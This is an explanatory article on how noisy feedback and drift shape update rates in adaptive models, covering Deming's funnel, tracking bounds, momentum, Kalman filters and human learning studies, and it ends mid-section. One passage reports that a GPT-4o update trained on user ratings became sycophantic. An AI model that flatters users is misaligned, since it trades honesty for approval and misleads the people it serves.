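# Over-updating in adaptive models: how noisy feedback teaches spurious correlations, and how update rates are limited

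## Adaptive models, noise and drift

An adaptive model is a statistical or machine-learning model whose parameters keep changing after deployment, in response to new data or feedback. Developers train many other models once, freeze the parameters and eventually ship a replacement. An adaptive model's feedback may consist of labels, measured errors, users' reactions, rewards or even its own predictions, and each piece moves the parameters by some amount. Choosing that amount is an old problem in statistics and control engineering, and the right choice depends on how noisy the feedback is and how fast the world changes.

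An adaptive email spam filter changes the weights it gives certain words, senders and links when a user moves a message into or out of the junk folder. A fixed filter becomes less effective over time because spammers keep changing their messages. *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift* (Fernando and Komninos, 2026) describes the same problem in detectors of phishing, messages that trick people into handing over personal information. *SpaLLM-Guard* (2025) reports that text-message spam detectors perform drastically worse on the latest messages.

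Recommenders can update much faster. Yandex Music, a Russian streaming service, has deployed a model on live traffic that learns mostly from plays, skips and occasional likes. According to the *Sona Technical Report* (2026), the service receives new parameters every ten minutes, and the model takes a median of 45 minutes to learn from a listener's action.

Language models tuned on user ratings are a newer case. The company behind the code editor Cursor retrains its coding model, Composer, on how programmers respond to its work. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that new versions can come as little as five hours apart. On a much smaller scale, Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, fine-tuned small language models every night on the day's attempts that a judge had accepted. When the model acted as its own judge, it improved for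 a while and then got worse.

### The update rule

Underneath all of these sits one rule:

new estimate = old estimate + η × error

The error is the new observation minus the old estimate, and η (eta) is the update rate, which machine-learning texts call the learning rate or step size and engineers call the gain. Suppose a recommender estimates that a listener finishes 60% of the jazz tracks it plays, and the listener skips one. The observation is 0 and the error is −0.6. With η = 0.1, the estimate falls to 54%. With η = 1, it falls to zero and no longer reflects any of the listener's earlier responses to jazz.

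Repeating the rule gives every past observation a weight. The newest has weight η, the one before it η(1−η), the one before that η(1−η)², and so on, so statisticians call the result an exponentially weighted average. If η instead shrinks as 1/n, where n is the number of observations so far, the rule produces the plain average, and new observations move the estimate less and less. This suits a quantity that never changes. A constant η lets the estimate follow a quantity that does change, but the estimate never stops fluctuating.

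In a neural network, a training step moves each parameter by η times a gradient (the slope of the error with respect to that parameter), so η is no longer simply the fraction of the error that the step removes. The number of steps and how often each example recurs also matter. Kongsilp's learning rate of 0.0001 is hard to interpret without knowing that a night's training ran for up to 40 steps and replayed the 150 most recent examples. The exact results below hold for a single running estimate. For a large network, they are a guide to the direction of an effect, but a much poorer guide to its size.

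### Why one surprise settles nothing

Noise is random variation in feedback that carries no information about the future. Drift is real change in what the model should predict. Psychologists call them stochasticity and volatility. In machine learning, the usual term for drift is concept drift, which Fernando and Komninos define as a change in P(x, y), the joint probability of inputs and labels. The inputs may change, as when spammers switch from writing about lotteries to writing about undelivered parcels. The right label for the same input may also change, as when a phrase that used to mark a bank's genuine alerts starts to come mostly from impostors.

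The listener who skipped a jazz track may have done so because the doorbell rang (noise) or because they have lost interest in jazz (drift). The estimate should stay where it was in the first case and fall a long way in the second, but the error is −0.6 in both, so it can't be used to tell them apart. Later observations can help, because a jump caused by noise tends to reverse at the next observation, while a jump caused by drift tends to persist.

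Noise and drift both make data look more erratic, so even a long run of errors leaves some ambiguity about how much each contributed. *Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026) points out that a learner has to infer the two jointly, because the more of the scatter it attributes to one, the less it can attribute to the other. The distinction matters because the best update rate rises with drift and falls with noise. In *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*, Piray and Daw (2021) stress that the rate depends on the relative size of the two, and criticize much earlier research for studying only one at a time.

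Over-updating means updating at a higher rate than the balance of drift and noise justifies, and under-updating means updating too slowly to follow real drift. In simple cases, an exact formula gives the best rate. A high rate can be right when drift is fast relative to noise. The rate also depends on the size of each update, so a model that changes every ten minutes can still have a low rate if each change is very small. Jackson and colleagues describe their training objective as noisy and say they need large batches to see progress, so any one programmer's reaction has little influence on a given update.

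A lower update rate reduces the effect of noise but does not correct bias. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic, and began withdrawing the update three days later. The training had included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the shift to several changes in combination, and says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. A bias of that kind pushes the model in the same direction every time, so averaging over more users does not remove it, and a smaller η would only have slowed the shift.

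### Deming's funnel

The harm from reacting to noise is easiest to see in a classroom experiment that the American statistician W. Edwards Deming made famous, crediting the idea to Lloyd S. Nelson. Someone drops a marble through a funnel onto a sheet of paper with a target on it. The marble rolls a little, and the person marks where it stops, then either moves the funnel or leaves it alone before dropping the marble again. Olsen (2007), in *Deming's Quality Experiments Revisited*, quotes Deming's purpose as "to demonstrate the unbelievable losses from over adjustment."

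Positions are measured along a line through the target, which is at zero. At drop n, the funnel is at fₙ and the marble stops at xₙ = fₙ + eₙ, where eₙ is random scatter with mean zero and variance σ². The funnel starts over the target, and Deming compared four rules for moving it. Reshef's *The Funnel Experiment* reprints Deming's worked example, which uses the same 15 scatter values for each rule.

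| Rule | Where the funnel goes next | Where drop n stops | Variance at drop n | Largest miss in the 15 drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stays over the target | eₙ | σ² | 5 |
| 2 | Shifts from its present position by the full last error, in the opposite direction | eₙ − eₙ₋₁ | 2σ² (from the second drop) | 10 |
| 3 | Goes to the point opposite the last resting place, as measured from the target | eₙ − xₙ₋₁ | nσ² | 16 |
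| 4 | Goes directly over the last resting place | eₙ + xₙ₋₁ | nσ² | 7 |

Rule 2 doubles the variance, even though it looks like common sense. The last error was pure scatter, so the correction has no bearing on the next drop and only adds a second, independent scatter to it. In Deming's example, the marble's scatter was 5 units to the right on the fifth drop and 5 to the left on the sixth. Rule 2 had by then put the funnel 5 units to the left of the target, so the sixth marble stopped 10 units out. Over all 15 drops, the average squared miss rises from 7.6 to 20.7. This is somewhat more than double because these scatters happen to change sign often.

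Under rule 3, the marble swings from side to side in ever wider arcs. Rule 4 ignores the target and produces a random walk, in which each step starts where the last one ended and nothing pulls the marble back. In Deming's example, every marble from the fourth drop onwards stops on the same side of the target. Georgantzas and Orsini, in *Tampering Dynamics*, compare rule 4 to the children's game of telephone and to a workplace where each new employee trains the next.

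Few adaptive models correct the whole of every error, so the useful case is the one in between, where the funnel moves by a fraction η of the last miss:

fₙ₊₁ = fₙ − ηxₙ = (1−η)fₙ − ηeₙ

After many drops the variance of the funnel's position settles at some value V. Because fₙ and eₙ are independent, V must satisfy V = (1−η)²V + η²σ², and solving this gives V = ησ²/(2−η). It is the long-run variance of any exponentially weighted average of independent observations, which Lucas and Saccucci state and the course notes *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts* derive term by term. The next marble adds its own scatter, σ², so the total is

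σ² + ησ²/(2−η) = 2σ²/(2−η)

At η = 1 this equals 2σ², the same as under rule 2. At η = 0.1 it is about 1.05σ², so mild tampering with a stable process increases it by only about 5% over σ².

All of this assumes a stable process, for which the best η is zero. Macgregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, objected that such situations are uncommon in the continuous process industries, where engineers had used active control with excellent results for decades. A simple example supports the objection. Suppose someone knocks the stand and shifts the funnel's aim by 3σ. Rule 1 never corrects the shift, so the mean squared miss stays at σ² + 9σ² = 10σ². Rule 2, Deming's example of a blunder, is back at 2σ² after one bad drop. With η = 0.1, the offset takes about 22 drops to shrink by nine tenths, after which the mean squared miss is nearly as low as it was before the knock. The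 funnel experiment demonstrates only the first of two opposite mistakes that Reshef lists, treating noise as a meaningful change and treating a real change as noise.

### Effective memory

The same variance formula turns η into something more intuitive. A plain average of N independent observations has variance σ²/N. Setting that equal to ησ²/(2−η) gives

N = (2−η)/η

This N is the model's effective memory, the number of equally weighted observations that would give an estimate as precise as the model's. N is 1 at η = 1, 19 at η = 0.1, 99 at η = 0.02, and 999 at η = 0.002.

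Effective memory measures precision, and observations older than it still carry some weight. With η = 0.02, the latest 99 observations carry about 86% of the total. A longer memory also makes the model slower to adapt. After a sudden change, a model with η = 0.02 needs about 114 observations to close 90% of the gap, and one with η = 0.002 needs about 1,150. Collecting that many may take a few seconds for a busy recommender, but could take years for a filter that learns from one person's junk folder.

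Noise makes individual parameter estimates less precise. In a model with many parameters, it can also slowly push parameters away from their starting values in directions that the data do not constrain. Engineers call this parameter drift. It is a fault inside the model, unlike drift in the world.

### Accidental correlations and shortcut features

A model with a short memory relies on few observations, and in a small sample many unrelated things line up by chance. For example, a spam filter might effectively remember ten messages and track 1,000 irrelevant features, such as whether the message arrived in an even-numbered minute. If each feature has a 50% chance of agreeing with the spam label on any message, the chance that it agrees on at least eight of the ten is 56 in 1,024. About 55 of the 1,000 features will therefore look like decent predictors of spam. Associations that exist in a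 finite sample only by chance are called accidental correlations. With 100 messages and the same 80% standard, the expected number of such features is less than one millionth.

A shortcut feature is different because it does predict the label in the training data but fails in other conditions. Fernando and Komninos mention earlier work in which a web address's presence in Google's index played a significant part in identifying phishing. The association is plausible, since phishing pages tend to be new and short-lived. But a new, legitimate shop may also be missing from the index, and a criminal who breaks into an established site can put a phishing page at an address Google already lists. In these cases, a filter that relies on the index will block the shop and let the phishing page through.

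Researchers often use "spurious correlation" for both accidental correlations and shortcuts, although the difference matters when setting an update rate. More data removes an accidental correlation, so a lower update rate protects against it. A model relies more on a shortcut as it sees more data of the same kind. When conditions change and the shortcut stops working, a low update rate prolongs the damage because the model needs many more observations to unlearn it.

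## How large an update should be

The funnel's target never moved, so the best update rate was zero. When the target drifts, a model with a rate of zero falls steadily further behind, so some higher rate must be best. In *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift*, Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui (2021) combine the errors caused by noise and drift in one formula. The formula applies to stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, in which each step moves the parameters against a noisy estimate of the gradient.

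### Three sources of error

Let xₜ be the model's parameters after t updates and xₜ* the parameters that would be best at that moment. The formula limits the squared distance between them, averaged over chance (E). For a constant update rate η,

E‖xₜ − xₜ*‖² ≲ (1 − μη)ᵗ‖x₀ − x₀*‖² + ησ²/μ + (Δ/(μη))²

The sign ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor", where the factor is the same for every problem.

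The model's average error forms a bowl over the parameters, with its lowest point at the best parameters, xₜ*. The bowl's smallest curvature in any direction is μ, and its largest is L. Where the curvature is small, the bowl is nearly flat and the gradient gives little guidance. The variance of the gradient estimates is at most σ², the noise level. The mean squared distance that the best parameters move between updates is at most Δ², so Δ measures drift.

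The first term is the start-up error. Each update multiplies it by 1 − μη, so it decays exponentially, and faster at a higher rate.

The second term comes from noise and does not fade, because each update adds a little new noise. For a single running estimate, where μ = L = 1, its exact value is ησ²/(2−η), the variance of the funnel's position. This value lies between ησ²/2 and ησ².

The third term, the drift term, comes from lag. Suppose the target moves by Δ in the same direction at every step. The model closes a fraction μη of the gap each time, so the gap stops growing when μη × gap = Δ. The gap is then Δ/(μη), and squaring it gives the drift term.

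### The best rate

Once the start-up error has gone, the noise term rises in proportion to η and the drift term falls with its square. Their sum is smallest where its slope is zero:

σ²/μ − 2Δ²/(μ²η³) = 0, so η* = (2Δ²/(μσ²))^(1/3)

The theorem covers only rates up to 1/(2L), so η* can't exceed that. Rates above 2/L are unstable in any case, because a step in the steepest direction overshoots the target and ends further from it than it began.

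Because of the cube root, errors in the inputs change the best rate less than proportionally. Multiplying the noise variance by eight only halves the best rate, and an estimate of Δ that is off by a factor of ten gives a rate that is off by a factor of 4.6.

When Δ/σ is at least √(μ/(16L³)), the formula reaches its cap. Cutler and colleagues call this the high drift-to-noise regime and find it mathematically uninteresting because the best rate is about as large as it would be without noise. But the regime matters in practice, because a model in it should update as fast as it safely can. In the low drift-to-noise regime, η* falls below the cap, and any rate above η* is over-updating. The bound can be used to estimate the extra error this causes.

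### A worked example

Suppose μ = L = σ = 1 and Δ = 0.01, so the target moves a hundredth of the noise level per step. This example is well inside the low regime, since the boundary between the regimes is at Δ/σ = 0.25. The best rate is about 0.058, which gives an effective memory of 33 observations. The table compares this rate with three others. Its last two columns give exact results for a single running estimate, first for a target that always moves in the same direction and then for one that moves in a random direction at each step.

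| η | Noise term | Drift term | Total from the bound | Exact, steady drift | Exact, random drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.0004 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.058 | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.031 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.010 |
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.013 |

In this example, the bound gives a larger error for updating too little than for updating too much. The error is about six times the minimum at η = 0.5 and about 46 times the minimum at η = 0.005. At the lower rate, the model trails the target by 200 steps, which is a distance of 2, or 4 when squared.

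Slower drift favors the smaller of these two rates. With Δ = 0.001, the best rate is about 0.013 and gives an error of about 0.02. The error at η = 0.5 is still 0.50, but the error at η = 0.005 has dropped to 0.045. The two rates are equally bad when Δ is about 0.0035. An engineer who doesn't know Δ therefore can't tell from the rate alone whether a model is updating too much or too little.

The direction of the drift matters as much as its speed. When the target wanders at random, its movements partly cancel before the model has caught up with them. The long-run error V of a running estimate satisfies V = (1−η)²V + η²σ² + Δ², which gives V = (η²σ² + Δ²)/(η(2−η)). In the example, this error is smallest at a rate of about 0.01. A rate of 0.058 triples it, and even a rate of 0.005 gives a smaller error than 0.058 does. So η*, which protects against the worst path a target can take with steps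 of a given size, is too high for a target that wanders at random.

The constant factor is another source of error. Sahu, Hogan and Wells (2026), in *On the Provable Suboptimality of Momentum SGD in Nonstationary Stochastic Optimization*, derive the same kind of bound but optimize it with a different constant, so their formula has 8Δ² where Cutler and colleagues have 2Δ². This puts the best rate in the example at 0.093. The bound is a good guide to how the rate should change when noise or drift changes, but the rate itself needs tuning on data.

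### The accuracy floor

Even at the best update rate, some error remains. In the low regime it is on the order of (Δσ²/μ²)^(2/3), so cutting the drift to an eighth cuts the error to a quarter. Two results from October 2026 show that no learner, however sophisticated, can improve on this scaling in the worst case.

*Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points* (Khodadadian, 2026) adds up the error over a whole run and measures drift by W, the sum of the target's squared movements. W gives more weight to a sudden change than to a gradual one of the same size. A move of one unit adds 1 to W if made in one jump, but only 0.01 if made in 100 equal steps. The best constant rate again comes from a cube root, with W divided by the number of steps in place of Δ².

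Khodadadian then asks how well any method could do on a one-dimensional target with independent Gaussian noise. Within a stated range of W, no estimator beats a well-chosen constant rate by more than a constant factor on the worst path, even if it sees all the observations, including future ones, before estimating. The upper limit is 8,192 times the lower one, so the proof shows how the error scales but leaves plenty of room for practical improvement.

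Sarkar, Mandal and Wells (2026), in *Minimax Optimality of Shampoo for Nonstationary Stochastic Optimization*, prove a matching limit for models with many parameters, which applies to every rule that uses only past data. A filter that estimates noise and drift may find the right rate without having it set in advance, but the same limit applies to it.

Drift also limits how accurately anyone can measure the model's performance. Zaichyk (2025), in *Learning under Distributional Drift*, studies how closely performance on the data so far predicts performance at the next step. The worst-case gap is of the order of 1/√T + C/T, where T is the number of observations and C is the total distance that the data distribution has moved. The first term shrinks with more observations, but the second is the average drift per step, which stays constant if the distribution keeps moving at the same speed. This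 limit also applies when a team compares two update rates on last month's data.

### Starting high and slowing down

A newly deployed model may start far from the best parameters, and updating at η* closes that distance slowly. If the squared distance in the example starts at 100, eight updates at η = 0.5 reduce the start-up term to 0.4, while the same reduction takes 92 updates at η*.

Cutler and colleagues therefore recommend step decay, which starts at the highest permitted rate and, after each stage, moves to the midpoint between the current rate and η*. In the example, the rates would be 0.5, 0.28, 0.17, 0.11 and 0.086. The first stage has to last until most of the start-up error is gone. From the second stage on, the stages get longer, because a lower rate needs more updates to average out the noise left by the higher one.

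If ℰ is the error floor and D is the initial squared distance, reaching the floor takes on the order of (σ²/(μ²ℰ)) × log(D/ℰ) updates with a constant η*, and (L/μ) × log(D/ℰ) + σ²/(μ²ℰ) with step decay. Step decay is faster in the example because the logarithm multiplies L/μ, which is 1, instead of σ²/(μ²ℰ), which is about 11. Up to constant factors, step decay takes roughly 18 updates and a constant η* takes roughly 80.

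The schedule stops lowering the rate at η*. If the rate kept shrinking as 1/n, which produces the plain average, the drift term would eventually become as large as the target's movement allows.

Lauand, Kontoyiannis and Meyn (2023) show in *The case for and against fixed step-size* that, when the target is fixed, a constant rate keeps the parameters fluctuating indefinitely, with a mean squared error proportional to the rate. Averaging the parameters over time removes most of the fluctuation. In many optimization problems the gradient then averages out to zero along the path, and a constant rate may be preferable. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards and successive observations depend on one another, there is typically also a bias proportional to the rate that averaging does not remove, so they recommend a rate that shrinks towards zero. This recommendation assumes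 that the target stays fixed, so a deployed model that learns from rewards in a changing world has to accept some of this bias to keep adapting.

### What the bound assumes

The bound requires strong convexity, meaning that the loss curves upwards by at least μ in every direction. Large neural networks do not satisfy this. Many settings of their parameters produce identical outputs, so the distance to the best parameters has no clear meaning, and researchers usually measure errors in the predictions instead. Sahu and colleagues expect their argument to extend to some weaker conditions but have not proved it.

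As the curvature μ approaches zero and the direction becomes flat, both lasting terms in the formula grow without limit. With no curvature, the gradient contains only noise, and n updates give the parameter a variance of nη²σ², which keeps rising with n. Lowering η slows this parameter drift but doesn't stop it.

The gradient estimates must also be unbiased, meaning right on average. If the feedback adds a constant push b to every gradient, the model settles at a distance b/μ from the target, whatever the update rate. User ratings that favour agreeable answers have this kind of bias, as with ChatGPT's sycophantic update. The assumption also fails when a model's decisions change its own data, although Cutler and colleagues extend their bound to cases where this effect is weak enough.

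Noise that persists from one observation to the next is easier to allow for. If a listener leaves the room and ten tracks play to the end, those ten "likes" carry little more information than one. Khodadadian multiplies the noise variance by (1+χ)/(1−χ), where χ is the correlation between neighbouring errors. At χ = 0.8 the multiplier is 9, which roughly halves the best rate. An engineer who treats such observations as independent will set the rate too high.

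The bound describes an average over many runs, but a deployed model runs only once. Cutler and colleagues also give a version that holds with a chosen probability, if extreme noise and extreme movements are assumed to be rare. For a probability of 99%, this version multiplies the floor by about 5.6, in addition to the unknown constant.

### Momentum and Adam

Engineers rarely use plain gradient descent. One modification, momentum, adds a fraction β of the previous step to each new step. This smooths out noise by mixing in older gradients. A gradient's influence lasts for roughly 1/(1−β) steps, or about ten at the common setting of β = 0.9. If the target has moved, the older gradients point toward its old position.

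Sahu and colleagues tested this on a bowl-shaped problem with 100 parameters and a target that took small random steps. At a step size of 0.1 and the highest of three noise levels, plain gradient descent had a mean squared error of 4.3, while heavy-ball momentum had an error of 40.7 with β = 0.9 and 401 with β = 0.99.

Most of that difference comes from over-updating. Each gradient eventually contributes 1 + β + β² + … = 1/(1−β) times its original step, so momentum of 0.9 makes the effective rate ten times the nominal one. It is fairer to compare heavy-ball at a step size of 0.01 with plain descent at 0.1. With those settings, in the same experiments, heavy-ball's error is 3.9 and plain descent's is 4.3 at the highest noise level, and they are 0.50 and 0.53 at the lowest. Momentum did no harm once the effective rates matched, and it helped where the plain rate was too low. At a step size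 of 0.01 and the lowest noise level, β = 0.5 cut the error from 1.04 to 0.34.

Sahu and colleagues also prove that some lag is unavoidable. After a sudden change, a model with fixed momentum must move in a poor direction for a number of steps proportional to (L/μ)/(1−β). The proof covers only step sizes up to a constant times (1−β)²/L, which are very small when β is high, and this accounts for part of the lag. They suggest clearing the accumulated momentum when new gradients repeatedly conflict with it, but they have not analysed how well this works.

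Adam, the default optimizer for large networks, keeps a running average of past gradients and another of their squares, and uses the second to give each parameter its own step size. Both averages can go out of date. *Adapt or Forget* (Sahu, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) derives an error bound for Adam with a separate term for each. The term for out-of-date gradients grows as β₁²/(1−β₁)², where β₁ is the fraction of the gradient average that Adam keeps at each step. That factor is 81 at β₁ = 0.9 and 9,801 at 0.99.

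In the simulations, plain gradient descent tracked the target better when drift dominated, and Adam did better when noise dominated. The evidence on drift comes from only three of the four test problems, because the fourth had none. Adam's disadvantage has not yet been proved unavoidable, since the theory compares upper bounds on the error and either bound may be loose.

Memory in the optimizer is not always harmful. Sarkar and colleagues show that Shampoo, an optimizer that combines momentum with a more elaborate rescaling of the gradient, reaches the best possible scaling if its settings suit the drift. They recommend more momentum when noise dominates and less when drift dominates. Default settings chosen for training on a fixed dataset are not guaranteed to achieve this scaling after deployment.

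### A measured case

Researchers choose the drift in a simulation, but Rajput, Schram and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Guided Online Ensemble for Non-stationary Data Streams in Fusion Science*, used records from DIII-D, a fusion experiment in San Diego. Magnetic forces bend the machine's large coils slightly during each experimental run, or shot, and the model had to predict the bending from electrical currents and magnetic measurements. This relationship changes as the machine wears, as crews maintain it and as physicists try new experiments.

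The researchers trained a neural network on 70% of 1,477 shots and kept the rest for validation and testing. They then ran it on later shots, numbered 150,000 to 160,000. A frozen copy had a mean absolute error of 0.119. A second copy received the true measurements after each prediction and trained on the latest shots before predicting the next one. Its error was 0.024, about 80% lower. The frozen model had also become overconfident, and its uncertainty estimates were off by about 22%, compared with 7% for the updated model.

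Rajput and colleagues kept the learning rate at 0.0001 and varied how much recent data the model learned from, training copies on the most recent 1, 5, 20, 40 or 200 shots. Two hundred shots covered about a week of operation. The best single copy used five shots, or roughly an hour. Each shot supplied 921 overlapping stretches of data, so even five shots provided about 4,600 training examples.

No single memory length suits every kind of change, since a short one adapts faster after a repair and a long one gives steadier estimates during slow wear. Averaging the predictions of all five copies reduced the error by a further 6%. Giving more weight to the copies that were more certain at the time brought the reduction to 10%, but this requires training and running five models.

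The conditions favoured frequent updating. Drift was substantial, and noise was low because sensors measured the right answer after every shot and the researchers removed shots with faulty readings. The test also replayed old records, so the model's predictions could not influence the data it learned from next. A recommender that learns from skips has far noisier feedback, and its own choices determine which tracks a listener can skip.

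## When uncertainty raises the update rate

The fusion researchers found a good memory length by trying several on recorded data. A Kalman filter instead calculates an update rate for each new observation from two variances, one for the uncertainty in the current estimate and one for the noise in the feedback. If either variance is wrong, the filter can raise the rate when it should lower it.

### The Kalman gain

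Suppose a quantity takes a random step of variance q between observations, and each observation adds noise of variance r. (In the earlier notation, q is Δ² and r is σ².) Just before an observation arrives, the estimate has an error with variance P. Moving the estimate a fraction K of the way towards the observation leaves an error variance of

(1−K)²P + K²r

The first part is what remains of the old error, and the second is the noise that the update lets in. The sum is smallest at

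K = P/(P + r)

This is the Kalman gain, another name for the update rate η. Each update reduces the error variance to Kr, and the target's next step adds q to it.

A larger P raises the gain because the current estimate is less reliable relative to a new observation, and a larger r lowers it because the observation is noisier. The variance of the prediction error is P + r, and the gain is the fraction of it that comes from uncertainty about the target, P/(P + r). The size of the prediction errors indicates only the sum P + r, which isn't enough to determine the gain.

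With q = 0.01, r = 1 and a very uncertain first guess (P = 100), the first four gains are 0.99, 0.50, 0.34 and 0.26. These are close to the weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 that a plain average would give each new observation. The gain then levels off at 0.095, where each observation removes as much uncertainty as the drift adds. The update rate therefore starts high and falls without a hand-designed schedule.

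The final gain satisfies K²/(1−K) = q/r, so K is roughly √(q/r) when drift is slow. This is a square root rather than the cube root in the earlier worst-case bound because the Kalman filter models the target as a random walk.

If q and r are fixed, the gain depends on how many observations the filter has had and not on their pattern, as Piray and Daw point out, so even a run of huge surprises has no effect on it. To respond to such a run, a filter must also estimate q or r from the data.

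### Mistaking noise for drift

Suppose the noise variance rises from 1 to 4 while the drift variance stays at 0.01. The right gain falls from 0.095 to 0.049.

A learner that assumes the noise never changes holds r at 1 and estimates q from the differences between successive observations, which have a variance of q + 2r. When the noise rises, this variance goes from 2.01 to 8.01. The learner attributes 2 to noise and the remaining 6.01 to drift, so its estimate of q is about 600 times too high and its gain rises to 0.87.

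| Learner | Assumed q | Assumed r | Gain | Effective memory | Error variance after each update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, before the noise rises | 0.01 | 1 | 0.095 | 20 | 0.095 |
| Correct, after the noise rises | 0.01 | 4 | 0.049 | 40 | 0.195 |
| Keeps its old gain | 0.01 | 1 | 0.095 | 20 | 0.245 |
| Attributes the extra noise to drift | 6.01 | 1 | 0.87 | 1.3 | 3.10 |

The last learner's error variance is about sixteen times the best possible, and not much below the 4 it would get by copying the latest observation. A learner that did not detect the change would have an error variance only 26% above the best. Nearly all the excess error comes from adapting the update rate based on a wrong assumption.

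The size of the learner's prediction errors gives little warning that its gain is too high, because their predicted variance of 7.9 is close to the true value of 7.1. The correlation between successive errors is a clearer sign. It would be zero with the right gain, but here it is −0.44, because the estimate keeps jumping to a noisy observation and having to come back.

The opposite mistake, treating drift as noise, can be nearly as harmful. If the drift variance q rises from 0.01 to 1 while r stays at 1, the right gain is 0.62. A learner that holds q at 0.01 and attributes all extra scatter to noise lowers its gain to 0.079, and its error variance is about nine times the best possible. Its successive prediction errors have a correlation of +0.79, because an estimate that lags behind its target repeatedly misses on the same side. An engineer can use the sign of this correlation to tell over-updating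 from under-updating.

A learner can avoid both mistakes by estimating q and r together, but it may need a lot of data. In the noisy example, the difference between neighbouring observations has a variance of 8.01, of which drift contributes only 0.01. For observations k steps apart, drift contributes kq and noise still contributes 2r, so drift matches noise only at 800 steps. If the noise level changes again within those 800 steps, the comparison is no longer valid.

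### A model that estimates both

Piray and Daw built a model of learning that estimates noise and drift together. It maintains many guesses at the pair of variances, each with its own Kalman filter, and gives more weight to the guesses that predict the observations well. (Statisticians call this a particle filter.)

Simulations tested the model on four kinds of data, combining drift variances of 0.5 and 1.5 with noise variances of 1 and 3. A Kalman filter that knew these variances would settle at a gain of 0.50 when both were low or both were high, 0.33 when only the noise was high, and 0.69 when only the drift was high. The model had to infer the variances, and its update rate correctly rose with drift variance and fell with noise variance.

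Piray and Daw then removed the part of the model that estimates noise. The model's update rate now rose when noise increased, because it could attribute the extra scatter only to drift. When they instead removed the part that estimates drift, the update rate fell when drift increased. Earlier models that treat noise as fixed and known also update faster when noise rises.

The full model also reconciles two findings about animals that had seemed to conflict. In an experiment by the psychologists Hall and Pearce, rats learned that a tone predicted a moderate shock. Rats that then heard the tone a few times without a shock learned faster when the shock later became stronger. In other experiments, animals rewarded after only some of the signals were slower to stop responding once the rewards ended than animals rewarded after every signal. The model treats a sudden break in a steady pattern as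 drift and learns faster, but treats steady irregularity as noise and learns more slowly. A model that estimates only drift wrongly predicts faster learning in both cases.

### People who speed up when feedback gets noisier

People can make the same mistake as the damaged model. In *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, Pulcu and Browning (2025) asked 70 people to choose repeatedly between two shapes that brought varying wins and losses. They changed the noise and the drift separately from block to block. Outcomes had a similar range in high-drift, low-noise blocks and in low-drift, high-noise blocks, so participants had to use the order of the outcomes to tell these two kinds of block apart.

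Participants updated faster when drift was high, as they should. Noise had no consistent effect overall, but when drift was low, more noise raised their update rates.

To find out why, Pulcu and Browning damaged an ideal statistical learner in several ways and compared its choices with people's. When it could not follow changes in noise, it raised its update rate under noise far more than people did. A learner that tracked both noise and drift, but only coarsely, matched people better. In the extreme case, it could register each only as "high" or "low". A learner that tracks both may therefore still over-update if its estimates are too rough to tell them apart.

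A much larger experiment found that people do get the direction right on average. In *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology*, Fang and Piray (2026) analysed data from 2,532 people who played an online game in which they positioned a bucket to catch bags of coins dropped by an invisible bird. The bird's movement along a line was the drift, and wind that blew the bags off course was the noise. Each player completed four blocks, one for each combination of high and low drift with high and low noise. The instructions described the bird and the wind but not how much the bird moved or how strong the wind was. Knowing about both may have made the task easier than choosing between shapes, where no story separated drift from noise.

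For each block, Fang and Piray measured how far players moved the bucket in proportion to their last miss. On average, players moved it further when drift was high and less far when noise was high. Individuals varied widely, and the researchers picked out three groups, using cut-offs from an earlier sample of 643 people:

| Group | People | Update rate when drift was high | Update rate when noise was high |
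|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 526 | Rose by more than average | Fell by more than average |
| Noise-blind | 349 | Rose by more than average | Also rose, by more than the average rise under drift |
| Drift-blind | 315 | Fell, by more than the average fall under noise | Fell by more than average |

The noise-blind players, about 14% of the sample, over-updated in windy conditions. They moved the bucket after bags that the wind had blown astray, and did so more eagerly as the wind grew stronger. More than half of the players met the criteria for none of the three groups, so the groups are extremes and don't divide people into types. Fang and Piray leave to future work whether a person stays in the same group over time.

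### How modest the links to symptoms are

Piray and Daw proposed that anxiety involves a failure to recognize noise, so that an anxious person reads chance setbacks as signs that the world has changed. Their damaged model reproduced results from several earlier studies, including one in which anxious people were quicker to switch after a loss. But the model also predicts generally higher update rates in anxious people, and one of the studies it was meant to explain found no significant effect of that kind.

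Fang and Piray tested the idea with questionnaires, which they condensed into two scores. One mainly reflected anxiety and depression, and the other mainly reflected gambling, with smaller contributions from problems such as compulsive buying and excessive gaming. Noise-blind players had higher anxiety and depression scores than drift-blind players (P = 0.023) and lower gambling scores (P = 0.006).

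These differences are small. The test statistics imply that, among blind players, group membership accounts for about 0.8% of the variation in anxiety and depression scores and 1.1% in gambling scores. Across all three groups, the difference in anxiety and depression was not statistically significant (P = 0.071).

In the whole sample, players' response to noise had no significant link to either score. People with more anxiety and depression had slightly higher update rates overall, a link that accounts for about half a percent of the variation. It appeared again when 723 of the participants played two more games, although it was stronger when they were avoiding losses than when they were seeking rewards. Since all the symptom scores came from online questionnaires, the results are weak evidence about people with a diagnosed disorder.

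Other evidence on anxiety is also unsettled. McCoy and Lawson (2025), in *The relationship between anxious traits and learning about changes in stochasticity*, varied noise and drift separately in a simpler choice task. Among their first 80 participants, high noise increased switching after losses more in those with more anxious traits. In a preregistered replication with 160 people, anxiety instead affected how often people repeated a winning choice, and the effect depended on both noise and drift. The experiments provide much stronger evidence that learners can mistake noise for drift than they do for any particular account of anxiety.

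### Windup

Estimated uncertainty can also grow too large when nothing surprising has happened. This occurs in recursive least squares, a standard method for updating a model that predicts with a weighted sum of its inputs.

With many weights, P becomes a matrix that records the uncertainty of each weight and of every combination of weights. Its inverse, P⁻¹, measures how much information the model has about them. To follow drift, engineers discount old information by a forgetting factor λ, slightly below 1, at every step:

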